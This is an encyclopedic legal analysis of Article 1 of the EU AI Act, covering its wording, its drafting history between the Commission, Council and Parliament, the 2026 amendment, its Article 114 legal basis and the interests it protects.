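# Article 1 of the EU AI Act: purpose and subject matter

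## What Article 1 says and how its wording was settled

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state without needing national legislation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the national governments sit, adopted it together in 2024. The Act prohibits some uses of AI, sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk, and regulates the general-purpose models on which many products run. Article 1, headed "Subject matter", has one paragraph on the law's purpose and a second on the kinds of rules it contains.

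EU laws begin with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the law and are not binding on their own. These are followed by the articles, which are binding. The Act's statement of purpose began as a recital and moved into an article during the legislative process.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the first recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. Under Article 113 of the Act, its provisions apply from different dates. Chapter I, which contains Article 1, has applied since 2 February 2025.

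### The text in force

Under paragraph 1, the Act is meant to improve how the internal market works and to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The internal market is the area in which goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states. Article 1 does not define "human-centric" or "trustworthy".

The sentence then turns to protection in a subordinate clause, "while ensuring a high level of protection" of health, safety and "fundamental rights enshrined in the Charter". This is the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which has the same legal rank as the EU treaties. The word "including" introduces democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection, which are most naturally read as part of the Charter rights rather than as separate items. The protection is "against the harmful effects of AI systems in the Union",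 and the sentence ends with "and supporting innovation".

Paragraph 2 lists seven kinds of rules, lettered (a) to (g). Point (a) covers harmonised rules, meaning one common set for the whole EU, on placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. Placing a system on the market means first making it available in the EU, and putting it into service means supplying it for first use or starting to use it oneself. Point (b) is "prohibitions of certain AI practices". Point (c) covers requirements for high-risk AI systems and obligations for their operators. High-risk systems are those in the product or use categories that the Act subjects to its main set of requirements, and operators are the companies and bodies that supply or use them.

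Point (d) is "harmonised transparency rules for certain AI systems". Point (e) deals with general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems, but it refers only to placing them on the market. Point (f) is "rules on market monitoring, market surveillance, governance and enforcement". Point (g) covers measures to support innovation, with a particular focus on smaller companies. The European Commission's *Article 1*, a page of its online AI Act Explorer, gives (g) in the wording from before July 2026, so readers may need to check the date of any copy they use for this point.

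### Four versions of one article

The Commission's 2021 version of Article 1 listed five kinds of rules and had no statement of purpose. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper in which Italy commented on the proposal row by row, reproduces the article in full. Italy wrote at length about the definition of an AI system but made no comment on Article 1.

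The Commission's proposal stated its purpose in recital 1, which is reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*. The aim was to improve the internal market through "a uniform legal framework" for AI. The recital also cited "overriding reasons of public interest, such as" strong safeguards for health, safety and fundamental rights, and the words "such as" left that list open-ended. Recital 1 did not name democracy, the rule of law or the environment, but it called for AI "in conformity with Union values", and recital 15 included democracy and the rule of law among those values.

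The Council settled its negotiating position, which it calls a general approach, on 6 December 2022. The text, published in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), kept the Commission's recital 1 and reworked the list in Article 1, but added no purpose paragraph to the article. The Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary in its online record of the legislative procedure. The European Parliament (2024) later published the amendments in the EU's Official Journal.

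| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of purpose | Recital 1 only | Recital 1 only | Recital 1 and Article 1 | Recital 1 and Article 1 |
| Internal market | First aim in recital 1 | First aim in recital 1 | Last in recital 1, absent from Article 1 | First aim in Article 1 |
| Democracy, rule of law, environment | Absent from recital 1 | Absent from recital 1 | Separate items beside fundamental rights | Under the Charter rights, after "including" |
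| Transparency rules | For four kinds of system | For "certain AI systems" | For "certain AI systems" | For "certain AI systems" |
| Supervision | Market monitoring and surveillance | Adds governance | Adds governance and enforcement | Includes governance and enforcement |
| Innovation | No point | Measures in support of innovation | Focus on SMEs and start-ups; sandboxes; less regulatory burden | Focus on SMEs, including start-ups |
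| AI Office | No point | No point | Separate point | No point |
| General-purpose AI models | No point | No point | No point | Separate point |
| Number of points in the list | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

### The purpose paragraph

The Parliament proposed putting the purpose into Article 1. Its amendment 140 inserted a new first paragraph with two main aims. One was to promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI. The other was "to ensure a high level of protection" for six interests: people's health and safety, their fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The amendment did not rank these interests. The paragraph ended with "while supporting innovation" and did not mention the internal market.

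The Parliament left the internal market out of Article 1 but kept it as a less prominent aim in recital 1. Amendment 3 rewrote the recital along the same lines as the article, but ended the purpose sentence with "while supporting innovation and improving the functioning of the internal market". The recital also kept the Commission's language on free movement, under which member states may not restrict AI systems unless the Act authorises it. The published amendments include no reasons, so it is unclear whether members left the market out of Article 1 on principle or because they thought the recital was sufficient.

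Parliament and Council then had to agree on one text in trilogues, which are three-way meetings with the Commission. The working tables for these meetings showed the three institutions' positions side by side, with a draft compromise in a further column. One of these tables comes with the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated 25 September 2023. The Presidency, the member state that chairs the Council's work for six months at a time, wrote the note to the member states' ambassadors in Brussels.

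The compromise in that table was already close to the final paragraph. It restored the reference to the internal market and put it first. It changed protection from a main aim ("to ensure") to an accompanying condition ("while ensuring"), and inserted the words "enshrined in the Charter, including" between fundamental rights and democracy. The Presidency described its package on Articles 1 and 2 as an attempt to reconcile the two sides. It asked the ambassadors whether they "would be flexible to include the new wording", which referred to democracy and the rule of law.

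The governments' text had no purpose paragraph and did not mention democracy in recital 1, so accepting either was a concession to the Parliament. The governments gave up nothing by putting the market back in first place, since it had always come first in their recital 1. The market is also the aim on which the Act's main legal basis depends.

It is less clear who drafted the Charter formula. A second note with the same title, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated 24 November, labels the origin of the agreed text in many rows of its table (Commission, Parliament, Council or Presidency), but not for the purpose paragraph. The Presidency certainly put the formula to the governments, but the formula may have come from the technical talks with the Parliament's negotiators, and the two tables are not enough to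 tell.

According to the same note, the trilogue of 2 and 3 October brought no agreement on "subject matter and scope", the heading that covers Articles 1 and 2. The purpose paragraph was probably not the main obstacle. In September the Presidency had singled out the exemption for national security in Article 2 as the hard part. Its November list of twelve topics for political agreement included that exemption but not the purpose paragraph, although the table still marked the paragraph's row in red, as open.

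The wording on the environment changed more between drafts than the wording on democracy. The September draft removed the environment from the Parliament's versions of recitals 1 and 1a and left only the word "sustainability" in Article 1. That word was still in Article 1 in the table of 24 November. Schönherr's *AI-Act Draft Status 21 January 2024* (2024), a law firm's copy of the consolidated draft, has "environmental protection" instead of "sustainability" in the purpose wording of recital 1, as does the final Article 1. Neither the November table nor the January draft identifies who asked for the change.

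The Parliament's recital 1 had also stated that certain AI systems can affect democracy, the rule of law and the environment, and that the sectors and uses listed in the annexes "specifically addressed" these concerns. The September draft kept the first statement without the environment and put the second in square brackets, which mark unsettled text. By January 2024, recital 1 contained neither statement. The recital still mentioned these interests, but it no longer referred to a part of the Act that dealt with them.

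### The list of rules

The Parliament's amendments 141 to 144 all concern the list, but the changes were less the Parliament's own work than their numbering suggests. Amendment 141 shortened the point on transparency by replacing the Commission's four kinds of system with "certain AI systems". The four were systems that interact with people, emotion recognition systems, biometric categorisation systems, and systems that generate or manipulate images, audio or video. The Council had made the same cut in the same words six months earlier, but the November table lists the Parliament as the origin.

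The Parliament's Amendment 142 added governance and enforcement to the Commission's "market monitoring and surveillance". The Council's version already included governance, so the Parliament contributed only "enforcement". The final text includes both governance and enforcement.

The wording on innovation changed in the same way. The Council had added "measures in support of innovation" in December 2022. Amendment 143 gave these measures a focus on small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and start-ups. It also mentioned a lighter regulatory burden for them and regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings where companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. The September draft kept the focus on small firms and cut the rest. By November "SMEs and start-ups" had become "SMEs, including start-ups", which treats start-ups as a kind of SME. Sandboxes stayed in the law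 even though the mention in Article 1 was cut. A second European Parliament page titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*, on the final vote, reports that member states must set them up at national level.

The Parliament wanted the AI Office to be an independent EU body, and its amendment 144 added a separate point to the list for the rules on the Office's establishment and functioning. In September the negotiators postponed this point until the talks on governance. In November the Presidency's column repeated the Parliament's wording, still in red, which suggests that the Council side was by then prepared to consider it. The final Article 1 has no such point. The negotiators must have dropped it after 24 November, but the tables do not cover that decision. An AI Office does exist under the Act, and "governance" in point (f) is broad enough to cover it.

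By contrast, the point on general-purpose AI models was in none of the three institutions' opening texts. The Council's version of December 2022 contained a new title on general-purpose AI systems, and the Parliament's contained obligations for what it called foundation models, but neither listed those rules in Article 1. The November table has no row for them there. The Presidency had held foundation models and general-purpose AI back for a separate note, ahead of the trilogue planned for 6 December. The point therefore probably dates from the last round of talks or the editing that followed, but neither table records who proposed it. Its late addition may also explain why paragraph 1, nearly final since September, mentions harm only from "AI systems", while paragraph 2 covers models too.

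The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 9 December 2023. The Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 21 May, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital legislation.

### The amendment of July 2026

Article 1 has changed once since then. The 2026 amending regulation, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026, and its first amendment replaces point (g). The focus of the innovation measures now includes small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs) as well as SMEs and start-ups. SMCs are companies that have outgrown the SME category without becoming large corporations. According to Recital 6, they tend to grow faster and innovate more than SMEs, have similar difficulties with administrative burden, and would otherwise be subject to the rules for large enterprises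 as soon as they crossed the SME threshold. Other provisions give effect to the new wording. SMCs may now, for instance, supply the technical documentation for a high-risk system in simplified form, as SMEs may.

The amending EU regulation left paragraph 1 unchanged. Its Recital 1 paraphrases the paragraph, mentioning the internal market, the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI, health, safety, fundamental rights and innovation, but omitting democracy, the rule of law and the environment. All three remain part of the Act's stated purpose, because a recital in an amending law cannot delete words from an article. The shorter version does fit the structure that the negotiators chose in 2023, in which fundamental rights already include those three.

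## The market aim and "human-centric and trustworthy" AI

The EU can legislate only where the treaties give it the power to. No treaty article gives it a power over artificial intelligence, or a general power to legislate on fundamental rights. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of one of the EU's two main treaties, the TFEU (Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union). That article lets the EU harmonise national laws to make the internal market work. The Act's purpose clause therefore has to start with the market, whatever the legislators' motives. Smuha (2025) identifies two motives in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the official text. One was that existing law did not fully cover AI's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The other, which alone brings the Act within Article 114, was the EU's fear that governments would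 write their own AI rules and split the European market.

### The argument from Article 114

The case for the Act's validity has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Under Article 114, the EU may harmonise national rules only in order to improve the internal market.
2. National rules on AI were diverging, or were likely to, in ways that would obstruct trade.
3. A law that meets this market condition may also pursue a high level of protection.
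4. The EU could therefore adopt the AI Act under Article 114, including its protective rules.

The leading case on the restriction to market-improving laws concerned tobacco. In 1998 the EU banned almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship, relying on what is now Article 114, and Germany challenged the ban. *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), case C-376/98, annulled the directive. The judges held that the treaty gives the EU no "general power to regulate the internal market". A law must "genuinely have as its object" better conditions for that market. It is not enough that national rules differ and create an abstract risk to trade. If it were, courts could hardly review the choice of legal basis.

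The ban failed because it was too broad. The judges would have accepted a ban on tobacco advertising in newspapers and magazines, because governments were tightening their rules and imported publications with such advertising would probably have met obstacles later. But banning advertisements on posters, parasols and ashtrays, or in cinemas, did nothing to help trade in those things. The directive also let governments keep stricter rules, and it had no clause guaranteeing free movement for products that complied with it. Advertising agencies in countries with laxer rules had an advantage, but the judges thought its effects on competition were too remote to justify the ban.

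A purpose clause is not enough by itself, since the Court checks whether a law "in fact pursues the objectives stated". The AI Act has a stronger case on free movement than the tobacco directive did, because recital 1 bars national restrictions that the Act does not authorise. Article 1 does not repeat that bar, which is a weakness because the Court looked for an operative provision in the tobacco directive. However, as a regulation, the Act sets the same rules in every member state.

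### Whether national rules were diverging

The legislature's evidence, in recital 3, is that certain Member States "have already explored the adoption of national rules" and that diverging rules "may lead to" a fragmented market. This evidence is thin because the recital identifies no country or law, and "may" is weaker than the tobacco judgment's requirement that future obstacles be "likely".

Later case law requires less detail in a preamble. *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* (Marušić) cites a judgment known as *Inuit II*, under which a preamble need only indicate the general situation that led to the law, without identifying the member states whose rules caused the problem. Some national law also existed already, such as the French rules on algorithmic transparency in the public sector mentioned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale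 and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). More national rules would very probably have followed, so this premise seems sound, although the recital offers little evidence for it.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius accept that common rules are defensible for high-risk systems, but object that the draft harmonised too much. They warn that it might deregulate more than it regulated, because it covered all AI systems but placed nearly all its duties on a small group of them. They describe a "cliff edge" between high-risk systems, which would have detailed rules, and the others, which would have practically none. Governments would be "effectively forbidden from regulating" the others.

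This serious drawback is hard to avoid under Article 114. If the Act let governments add stricter rules wherever they liked, it would start to resemble the directive that the Court annulled. However, the legislature could say more clearly which matters it was leaving to national law. Recital 9 of the final text does some of this, and is relevant to the worked example below.

### Whether a market law may protect people

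The tobacco judgment supports the premise about protection. If a law meets the market condition, the legislature may rely on Article 114 even where public health is "a decisive factor in the choices to be made". The judges added that the treaty requires a high level of health protection when the EU harmonises national rules.

Since then the European Court of Justice has upheld far-reaching laws on this basis. In 2006 it dismissed Germany's action against a later directive on tobacco advertising. On 4 May 2016 it upheld the 2014 Tobacco Products Directive in *Philip Morris* (C-547/14) and two related cases. The directive included extensive standardisation of packaging and a future EU-wide ban on menthol cigarettes, according to European Sources Online's *Judgments in Cases C-358/14 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2016). Barristers at Monckton Chambers report that the Court rejected the tobacco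 companies' argument that the directive was a public health measure in disguise. The menthol ban helps the AI Act's defenders because it shows that Article 114 can support an outright prohibition. Critics see the same cases as evidence of overreach. Delhomme's *Internal Market as an Excuse* (2017) describes an EU that uses its market powers to fight smoking, drinking and bad diets despite having limited competence in these areas.

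The tobacco cases concern health, though, while much of the AI Act concerns fundamental rights. Article 114(3) requires a high level of protection for health, safety, the environment and consumers, but does not mention fundamental rights. The Charter binds the EU legislature whenever it acts, but does not give the EU any new powers. The argument is therefore weakest where it moves from protecting health to protecting rights.

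Marušić defends that step by distinguishing a common market, which needs only the removal of national barriers, from a regulated common market, where sellers must also meet conditions set in the public interest, such as non-discrimination and human oversight. Marušić argues that Article 114 now supports both, because in digital markets the EU builds the market by writing its common rules. This fits the Act, under which a company that meets the requirements can sell in every member state.

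Marušić accepts, however, that the legal basis is weaker if protecting rights is the Act's core aim rather than incidental to building the market. It is hard to tell which it is, because the requirements for a hiring tool or an exam-monitoring system exist mostly because of the risk to people's rights, but are also conditions for selling the product across the EU. The tobacco judgment favours the Act here because its test is whether a law really improves the market, not whether that was the main reason for passing it.

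The Court may soon address this again, because Hungary has asked it to annul the European Media Freedom Act, another law based on Article 114. Hungary argues in its application, published on EUR-Lex, that this law does not govern the economic side of media services. The case was still pending in January 2026, according to the Civil Liberties Union for Europe's *Third Party Observations to the Case C-486/24* (2026).

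Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, raise a different problem, which would remain even if the legal basis were secure. They argue that the Act's combination of two traditions of EU law, product safety and fundamental rights, can fail if it ignores the structural differences between them. Product safety law mostly applies in advance, when a manufacturer tests a type of product, reduces its risks and certifies it. Rights law usually concerns whether a particular person has suffered an unjustified interference, and a court may have to weigh the reasons for it. An AI system could pass every test and still treat one applicant unlawfully. Marušić also reports Almada and Petit's view that the Act gives slightly more weight to safety than to rights, and that under Article 114 it creates regulatory procedures but no new rights obligations.

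Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius made a similar criticism of the draft. They expected standards bodies with no experience of fundamental rights to write the detailed rules, and providers to assess their own compliance. The final Act partly addresses this. It lets people complain to an authority about an infringement, which the draft did not, and requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them. But most of the Act's duties still fall on the companies that make the product.

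### The small role of Article 16

The Act has a second legal basis, Article 16 TFEU, which lets the EU make rules on the protection of personal data. Recital 3 limits this basis to the Act's restrictions on three uses of AI in law enforcement: remote biometric identification, risk assessments of individuals and biometric categorisation. The Commission's 2021 draft had used it only for restrictions on real-time biometric identification in public places.

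The European Parliament's amendment 5 deleted the sentences that confined Article 16 to law enforcement. Its amendment 6 would have based the whole Act on Article 16, alongside Article 114, because AI often relies on large volumes of data and many systems process personal data. This would have given the Act a legal basis concerned with protecting people as well as one concerned with trade. The negotiators kept the Commission's approach and lengthened the list of rules.

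The legislature relied on Article 114 alone for most of the Act's protection of rights. Article 16 covers none of the requirements for hiring tools, credit scoring or exam monitoring. This weakens Marušić's conclusion that the addition of Article 16 in recital 3 suggests Article 114 alone cannot balance rights and product safety.

The European Union's 2026 amending regulation goes further in this direction, as Article 114 is its only legal basis. The European Commission's proposal for the regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), describes this as "in line with the original legal basis", without mentioning Article 16. The Parliament did not revive its earlier position. The text of its June 2026 vote, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), also refers to Article 114 and not to Article 16.

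Yet the amending regulation does deal with personal data. It lets more companies process sensitive data, where strictly necessary, to find and correct bias in AI systems. It also bans AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Recital 11 justifies the bans by the need to protect people and to give providers and users of AI systems clarity about their duties. Neither Recital 10 nor Recital 11 mentions diverging national laws. The legislature hardly made a market argument for a uniform ban in these recitals, though there may well be a good one.

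### An example: a national ban on reading shoppers' emotions

Suppose a member state wants to protect privacy and dignity by banning shops from using AI that infers customers' emotions from their faces. The Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but not in shops, where it is classed as high-risk and the shop must tell customers about it.

If the government banned the *sale* of such systems, it would almost certainly lose. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius read the draft as fully harmonising the marketing of all AI systems, and little in the final Act suggests a different reading. Article 114 allows exceptions, but they are narrow and need the Commission's approval. One covers national measures based on new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, where the problem is specific to that country.

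Whether a government may ban *use* is less clear. Recital 1 counts against such a ban, because it expressly mentions use and allows only the restrictions that the Act authorises. Article 2(11) lets governments give workers more protection, and Article 5(5) lets them pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification (recognising who people are from a distance), but neither provision covers detecting a customer's mood.

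Recital 9 leaves some room for other national laws that limit the use of AI, if they fall outside the Act's scope or pursue legitimate public interests "other than those pursued by this Regulation". The examples are labour law and the protection of minors, in so far as these laws are not specific to AI. The planned ban is specific to AI, and privacy and dignity are Charter rights, which Article 1 already includes among the interests that the Act protects. The purpose clause therefore weakens the government's case. Listing more interests in Article 1 leaves fewer independent grounds for national law, so the Parliament may have narrowed the space for stronger national protection when it fought for a longer list.

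The government would still have arguments. Recitals do not bind on their own. Article 26(3) leaves room for other duties that national law places on those who use high-risk systems, which might include a duty not to use one in a shop. The government could also cite *Philip Morris*, where, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain, the Court let governments add packaging rules partly because the directive harmonised only "certain" aspects of packaging. The AI Act's recital 8 similarly refers to rules on the use of "certain AI systems". But Article 1(2)(a) covers the use of "AI systems" without the word "certain", which weakens the comparison.

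Even if the government won on this point, it would still have to show that the ban was a proportionate restriction on trade. An AI-specific ban would probably fail, though the text leaves enough doubt for a serious lawsuit. A general law against secretly analysing children's behaviour in shops, by any method, would be easier to defend.

### What "human-centric" and "trustworthy" mean

Article 3, which contains the Act's definitions, doesn't define "human-centric" or "trustworthy". The 2026 amending regulation added definitions of small and medium-sized companies and of small mid-caps, but not of these two terms. Readers have to rely on the recitals and on the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in 2019.

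Under recital 6, human-centric AI should be "a tool for people", with human well-being as its ultimate aim. The Parliament had proposed a more demanding version in amendment 15, under which AI was not to replace "human autonomy" or take away people's individual freedom, and was primarily to serve the needs of society and the common good. The final recital omits all of this. A system that takes decisions out of people's hands but makes them better off could be human-centric under the final wording, though it would be hard to reconcile with the Parliament's.

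The guidelines are more helpful on "trustworthy". They require AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements for achieving this. Recital 27 repeats the seven as "non-binding ethical principles", and under recital 7 the rules on high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. The principles correspond to the duties that Smuha describes, although loosely in places.

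| Principle from the 2019 guidelines | Closest duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Data quality and governance |
| Transparency | Documentation and information for users of the system |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Measures against bias; rights assessment by some users |
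| Societal and environmental well-being | No direct counterpart |
| Accountability | Automatic logs; registration in an EU database |

The guidelines were a compromise between people with different interests. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount that some members of the expert group described pressure from industry. The group dropped the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from its policy recommendations. The Act is stricter in this respect because it prohibits some practices.

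### Uptake and innovation

The Act is more than a safety law because it also aims to "promote the uptake" of AI. The EU wants people, companies and public bodies to use AI, provided that it is human-centric and trustworthy. This aim rests on the economic theory that people will use a technology more if they have reason to trust it, so protective rules can increase demand. Smuha traces the theory to the 2018 strategy in which the Commission sought an ethical and legal framework to build trust and give Europe a competitive edge.

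"Supporting innovation" is about the companies and researchers who develop AI. It is why the Act contains regulatory sandboxes and relief for smaller companies, and why it excludes systems built solely for scientific research. Article 1 does not require the innovation to be trustworthy, although recital 8 mentions AI systems "in line with Union values". In the negotiations over that recital, the Parliament wanted the Act to promote "AI made in Europe", but the final text promotes "the European human-centric approach to AI", which does not depend on where a system comes from.

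In its 2025 proposal, the European Commission described the Act's purpose as promoting "innovation and the uptake of AI" while ensuring a high level of protection. It put innovation first and left out "human-centric" and "trustworthy", though it had used both words in the previous sentence. Article 1 gives less support to the uptake of AI in general. A government that pushed schools to adopt unreliable AI tools would increase uptake, but not the kind the Act is meant to promote.

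### Whether acceptable risk makes AI trustworthy

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), written before the Act's text was final, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU confuses trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. They reviewed research on trust in institutions and on public-sector AI, and concluded that trust is more complicated than the EU assumes. A benefits office might use a system with a low error rate and still give claimants good reason to distrust it, for instance if the office has treated them badly before or ignores their appeals. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt doubt that the EU can produce trust through this kind of regulation, and warn that people may trust AI systems more or less than the systems deserve.

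The Act's wording largely supports them. Under Article 9(5), a provider of a high-risk system must reduce risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable", and in most cases the provider makes that judgement first. Recital 3 presents a high level of protection as the way "to achieve trustworthy AI". Most systems outside the regulated categories face no new requirements, so the Act gives people no particular reason to trust those systems.

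The best reply is that a law needs a standard that companies can follow and authorities can check. Inspectors can examine test results, logs and oversight procedures more easily than they can judge whether an institution deserves trust. On this view, acceptable risk is a minimum condition and the seven principles describe the fuller ideal. Recital 27 relates the guidelines to the binding rules in roughly this way. The right to complain and the rights assessments also address the conduct of the institutions that use AI, beyond the quality of the product.

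This is a good defence of the Act's requirements, but a weaker defence of the word "trustworthy" in Article 1. If the requirements are only a minimum, a system that meets them is legal to sell but may not deserve anyone's trust.

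## The protected interests, from health to the environment

The rest of the Act treats the interests listed in Article 1 very unequally. Health, safety and fundamental rights appear in almost every important test. The protection of democracy and the rule of law depends mainly on one heading in the list of high-risk uses, and that of the environment depends mainly on a few reporting rules and some voluntary standards.

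### Health and safety

Article 168 TFEU and Article 35 of the Charter require a high level of health protection in all EU policies. Safety has no Charter article of its own. The concept comes from product law, where a safe product is one that does not injure people in normal or foreseeable use. The AI Act's concept of harm is wider. The European Parliament's Amendment 14 added "physical, psychological, societal or economic harm" to a recital on AI's risks, and recital 5 of the final Act keeps this wording.

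Article 6(1), the main safety rule, makes an AI system high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to check the product. These laws cover products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The provider of a high-risk system must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (Article 9) and design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14).

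The 2026 amending regulation narrowed the category of safety components, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that shortens the wait for a lift would normally be excluded, while software that controls the lift's brakes would be included.

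The amending regulation also exempted machinery from most of the Act. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Fundamental rights

The Charter's rights range from dignity and privacy to education, non-discrimination and a fair trial. Most are not absolute. Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, a law may limit them if it respects their essence and is proportionate. The European Union applied this test in 2026 to its new ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images. Recital 14 of the amending regulation states that the ban restricts free expression and the freedom to conduct a business. It describes the restriction as proportionate, partly because the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented.

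Fundamental rights have the most support in the Act's binding rules:

- Article 5 prohibits practices such as social scoring and building facial recognition databases from images scraped indiscriminately from the internet.
- Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, education, public benefits and policing.
- Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data and correct it.
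- Article 27 makes some users assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They include public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance.
- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

### Democracy and the rule of law

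Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) lists democracy and the rule of law among the values on which the EU is founded. The Charter mentions them in its preamble, but none of its articles grants a right to either. Recital 1 of the final AI Act (Council of the EU, 2024) separately calls for AI "in accordance with Union values". Democracy and the rule of law would therefore have had a place in the Act even without the reference to the Charter in Article 1.

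A 2020 EU regulation on protecting the EU budget defines the rule of law as including legal certainty, independent courts, equality before the law and a ban on arbitrary executive power. Point 8(a) of Annex III protects some of these principles by classing AI systems as high-risk if they help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. Article 5 prohibits using AI to predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. It also requires a judge or an independent authority to approve police use of live facial recognition in public places.

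Point 8(b), which the Parliament proposed in 2023, is meant to protect democracy. It covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or the way people vote. It leaves out tools that voters never encounter directly, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics. The Parliament also wanted to class the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms as high-risk, but the negotiators dropped that proposal.

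Article 50(4) also requires users of AI to disclose deepfakes. They must disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest too, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which Article 3(65) defines to include negative effects on "the society as a whole".

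### Environmental protection

Article 37 of the Charter requires EU policies to integrate a high level of environmental protection. The official explanations of the Charter give this article as an example of a principle, which is weaker than a right. Under Article 52(5), courts may use a principle only to interpret laws that implement it and to rule on whether those laws are valid, so nobody can claim a cleaner environment in court on the basis of Article 37 alone.

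The Act contains few binding environmental duties. The definition of a "serious incident" in Article 3(49) includes serious harm to the environment, and Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report such incidents. Providers of general-purpose models must document the models' known or estimated energy consumption under Annex XI and provide this documentation to the AI Office on request. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless their models pose systemic risks.

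Other provisions are softer. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct on environmental sustainability. Article 112 requires the Commission to report by August 2028 on standards for energy-efficient models and to consider whether binding measures are necessary. Article 40(2) requires the Commission to ask Europe's standards bodies for documents on reducing the energy and other resources that high-risk systems consume, and on developing general-purpose models efficiently. This text almost certainly survived the 2026 amendments to the same paragraph, because under their official wording a subparagraph "is added" and nothing is deleted. Osborne Clarke, however, considers its survival unclear.

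Two articles of the Act relax rules for environmental reasons, among others. Article 46 lets an authority allow a high-risk system onto the market before its formal assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons that include environmental protection. Article 59 lets developers reuse personal data in a regulatory sandbox for projects in the public interest, including work on pollution and climate change. The Parliament also thought AI could help the environment. In amendment 13, it called for a "predictable and proportionate environment for low-risk industrial solutions", so that companies would invest in AI tools that help them reach carbon neutrality.

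The Parliament nevertheless proposed much stronger environmental duties than the Act contains.

| Parliament's proposal, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|
| All operators to make their best efforts to develop and use AI sustainably | Non-binding principle in recital 27; voluntary codes |
| Providers of high-risk systems to assess risks to the environment | Dropped |
| High-risk systems to record their energy consumption and allow measurement of their environmental impact | No such duty; standards on resource use |
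| Users of high-risk systems to assess foreseeable environmental harm | Assessment covers fundamental rights only |
| Commission able to add high-risk uses because of environmental harm | Dropped |
| Developers of foundation models to reduce energy use and waste, and to measure consumption | Documentation of energy consumption; standards on efficiency |

The Commission's 2021 proposal already included incident reporting and the voluntary codes. The Parliament mostly gained the energy documentation and the standards, so it got more information about AI's energy use but no duty to reduce it.

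### What "including" adds

Article 1 uses the word "including" to link democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection to the Charter's fundamental rights, and this link can be read in at least three ways.

1. **The narrow reading.** Article 1 protects the three interests only as far as Charter rights already do. Democracy then means rights such as voting and free expression, and the rule of law means rights such as a fair trial.
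2. **The broad reading.** For the purposes of this Act, the three interests count as fundamental rights. Wherever a later article mentions risks to "fundamental rights", it covers them too.
3. **The separate reading.** The three are interests in their own right, next to health, safety and fundamental rights, as in the Parliament's amendment 140.

The recitals support both readings. Recital 48 supports the broad one, since it refers to "the fundamental right to a high level of environmental protection". That is a surprising description of Article 37 of the Charter, which sets out a principle, and a recital cannot turn a principle into a right. Recital 2 supports the separate reading, because it lists democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection alongside people and companies. It comes from the Parliament's amendment 4, which had a similar list.

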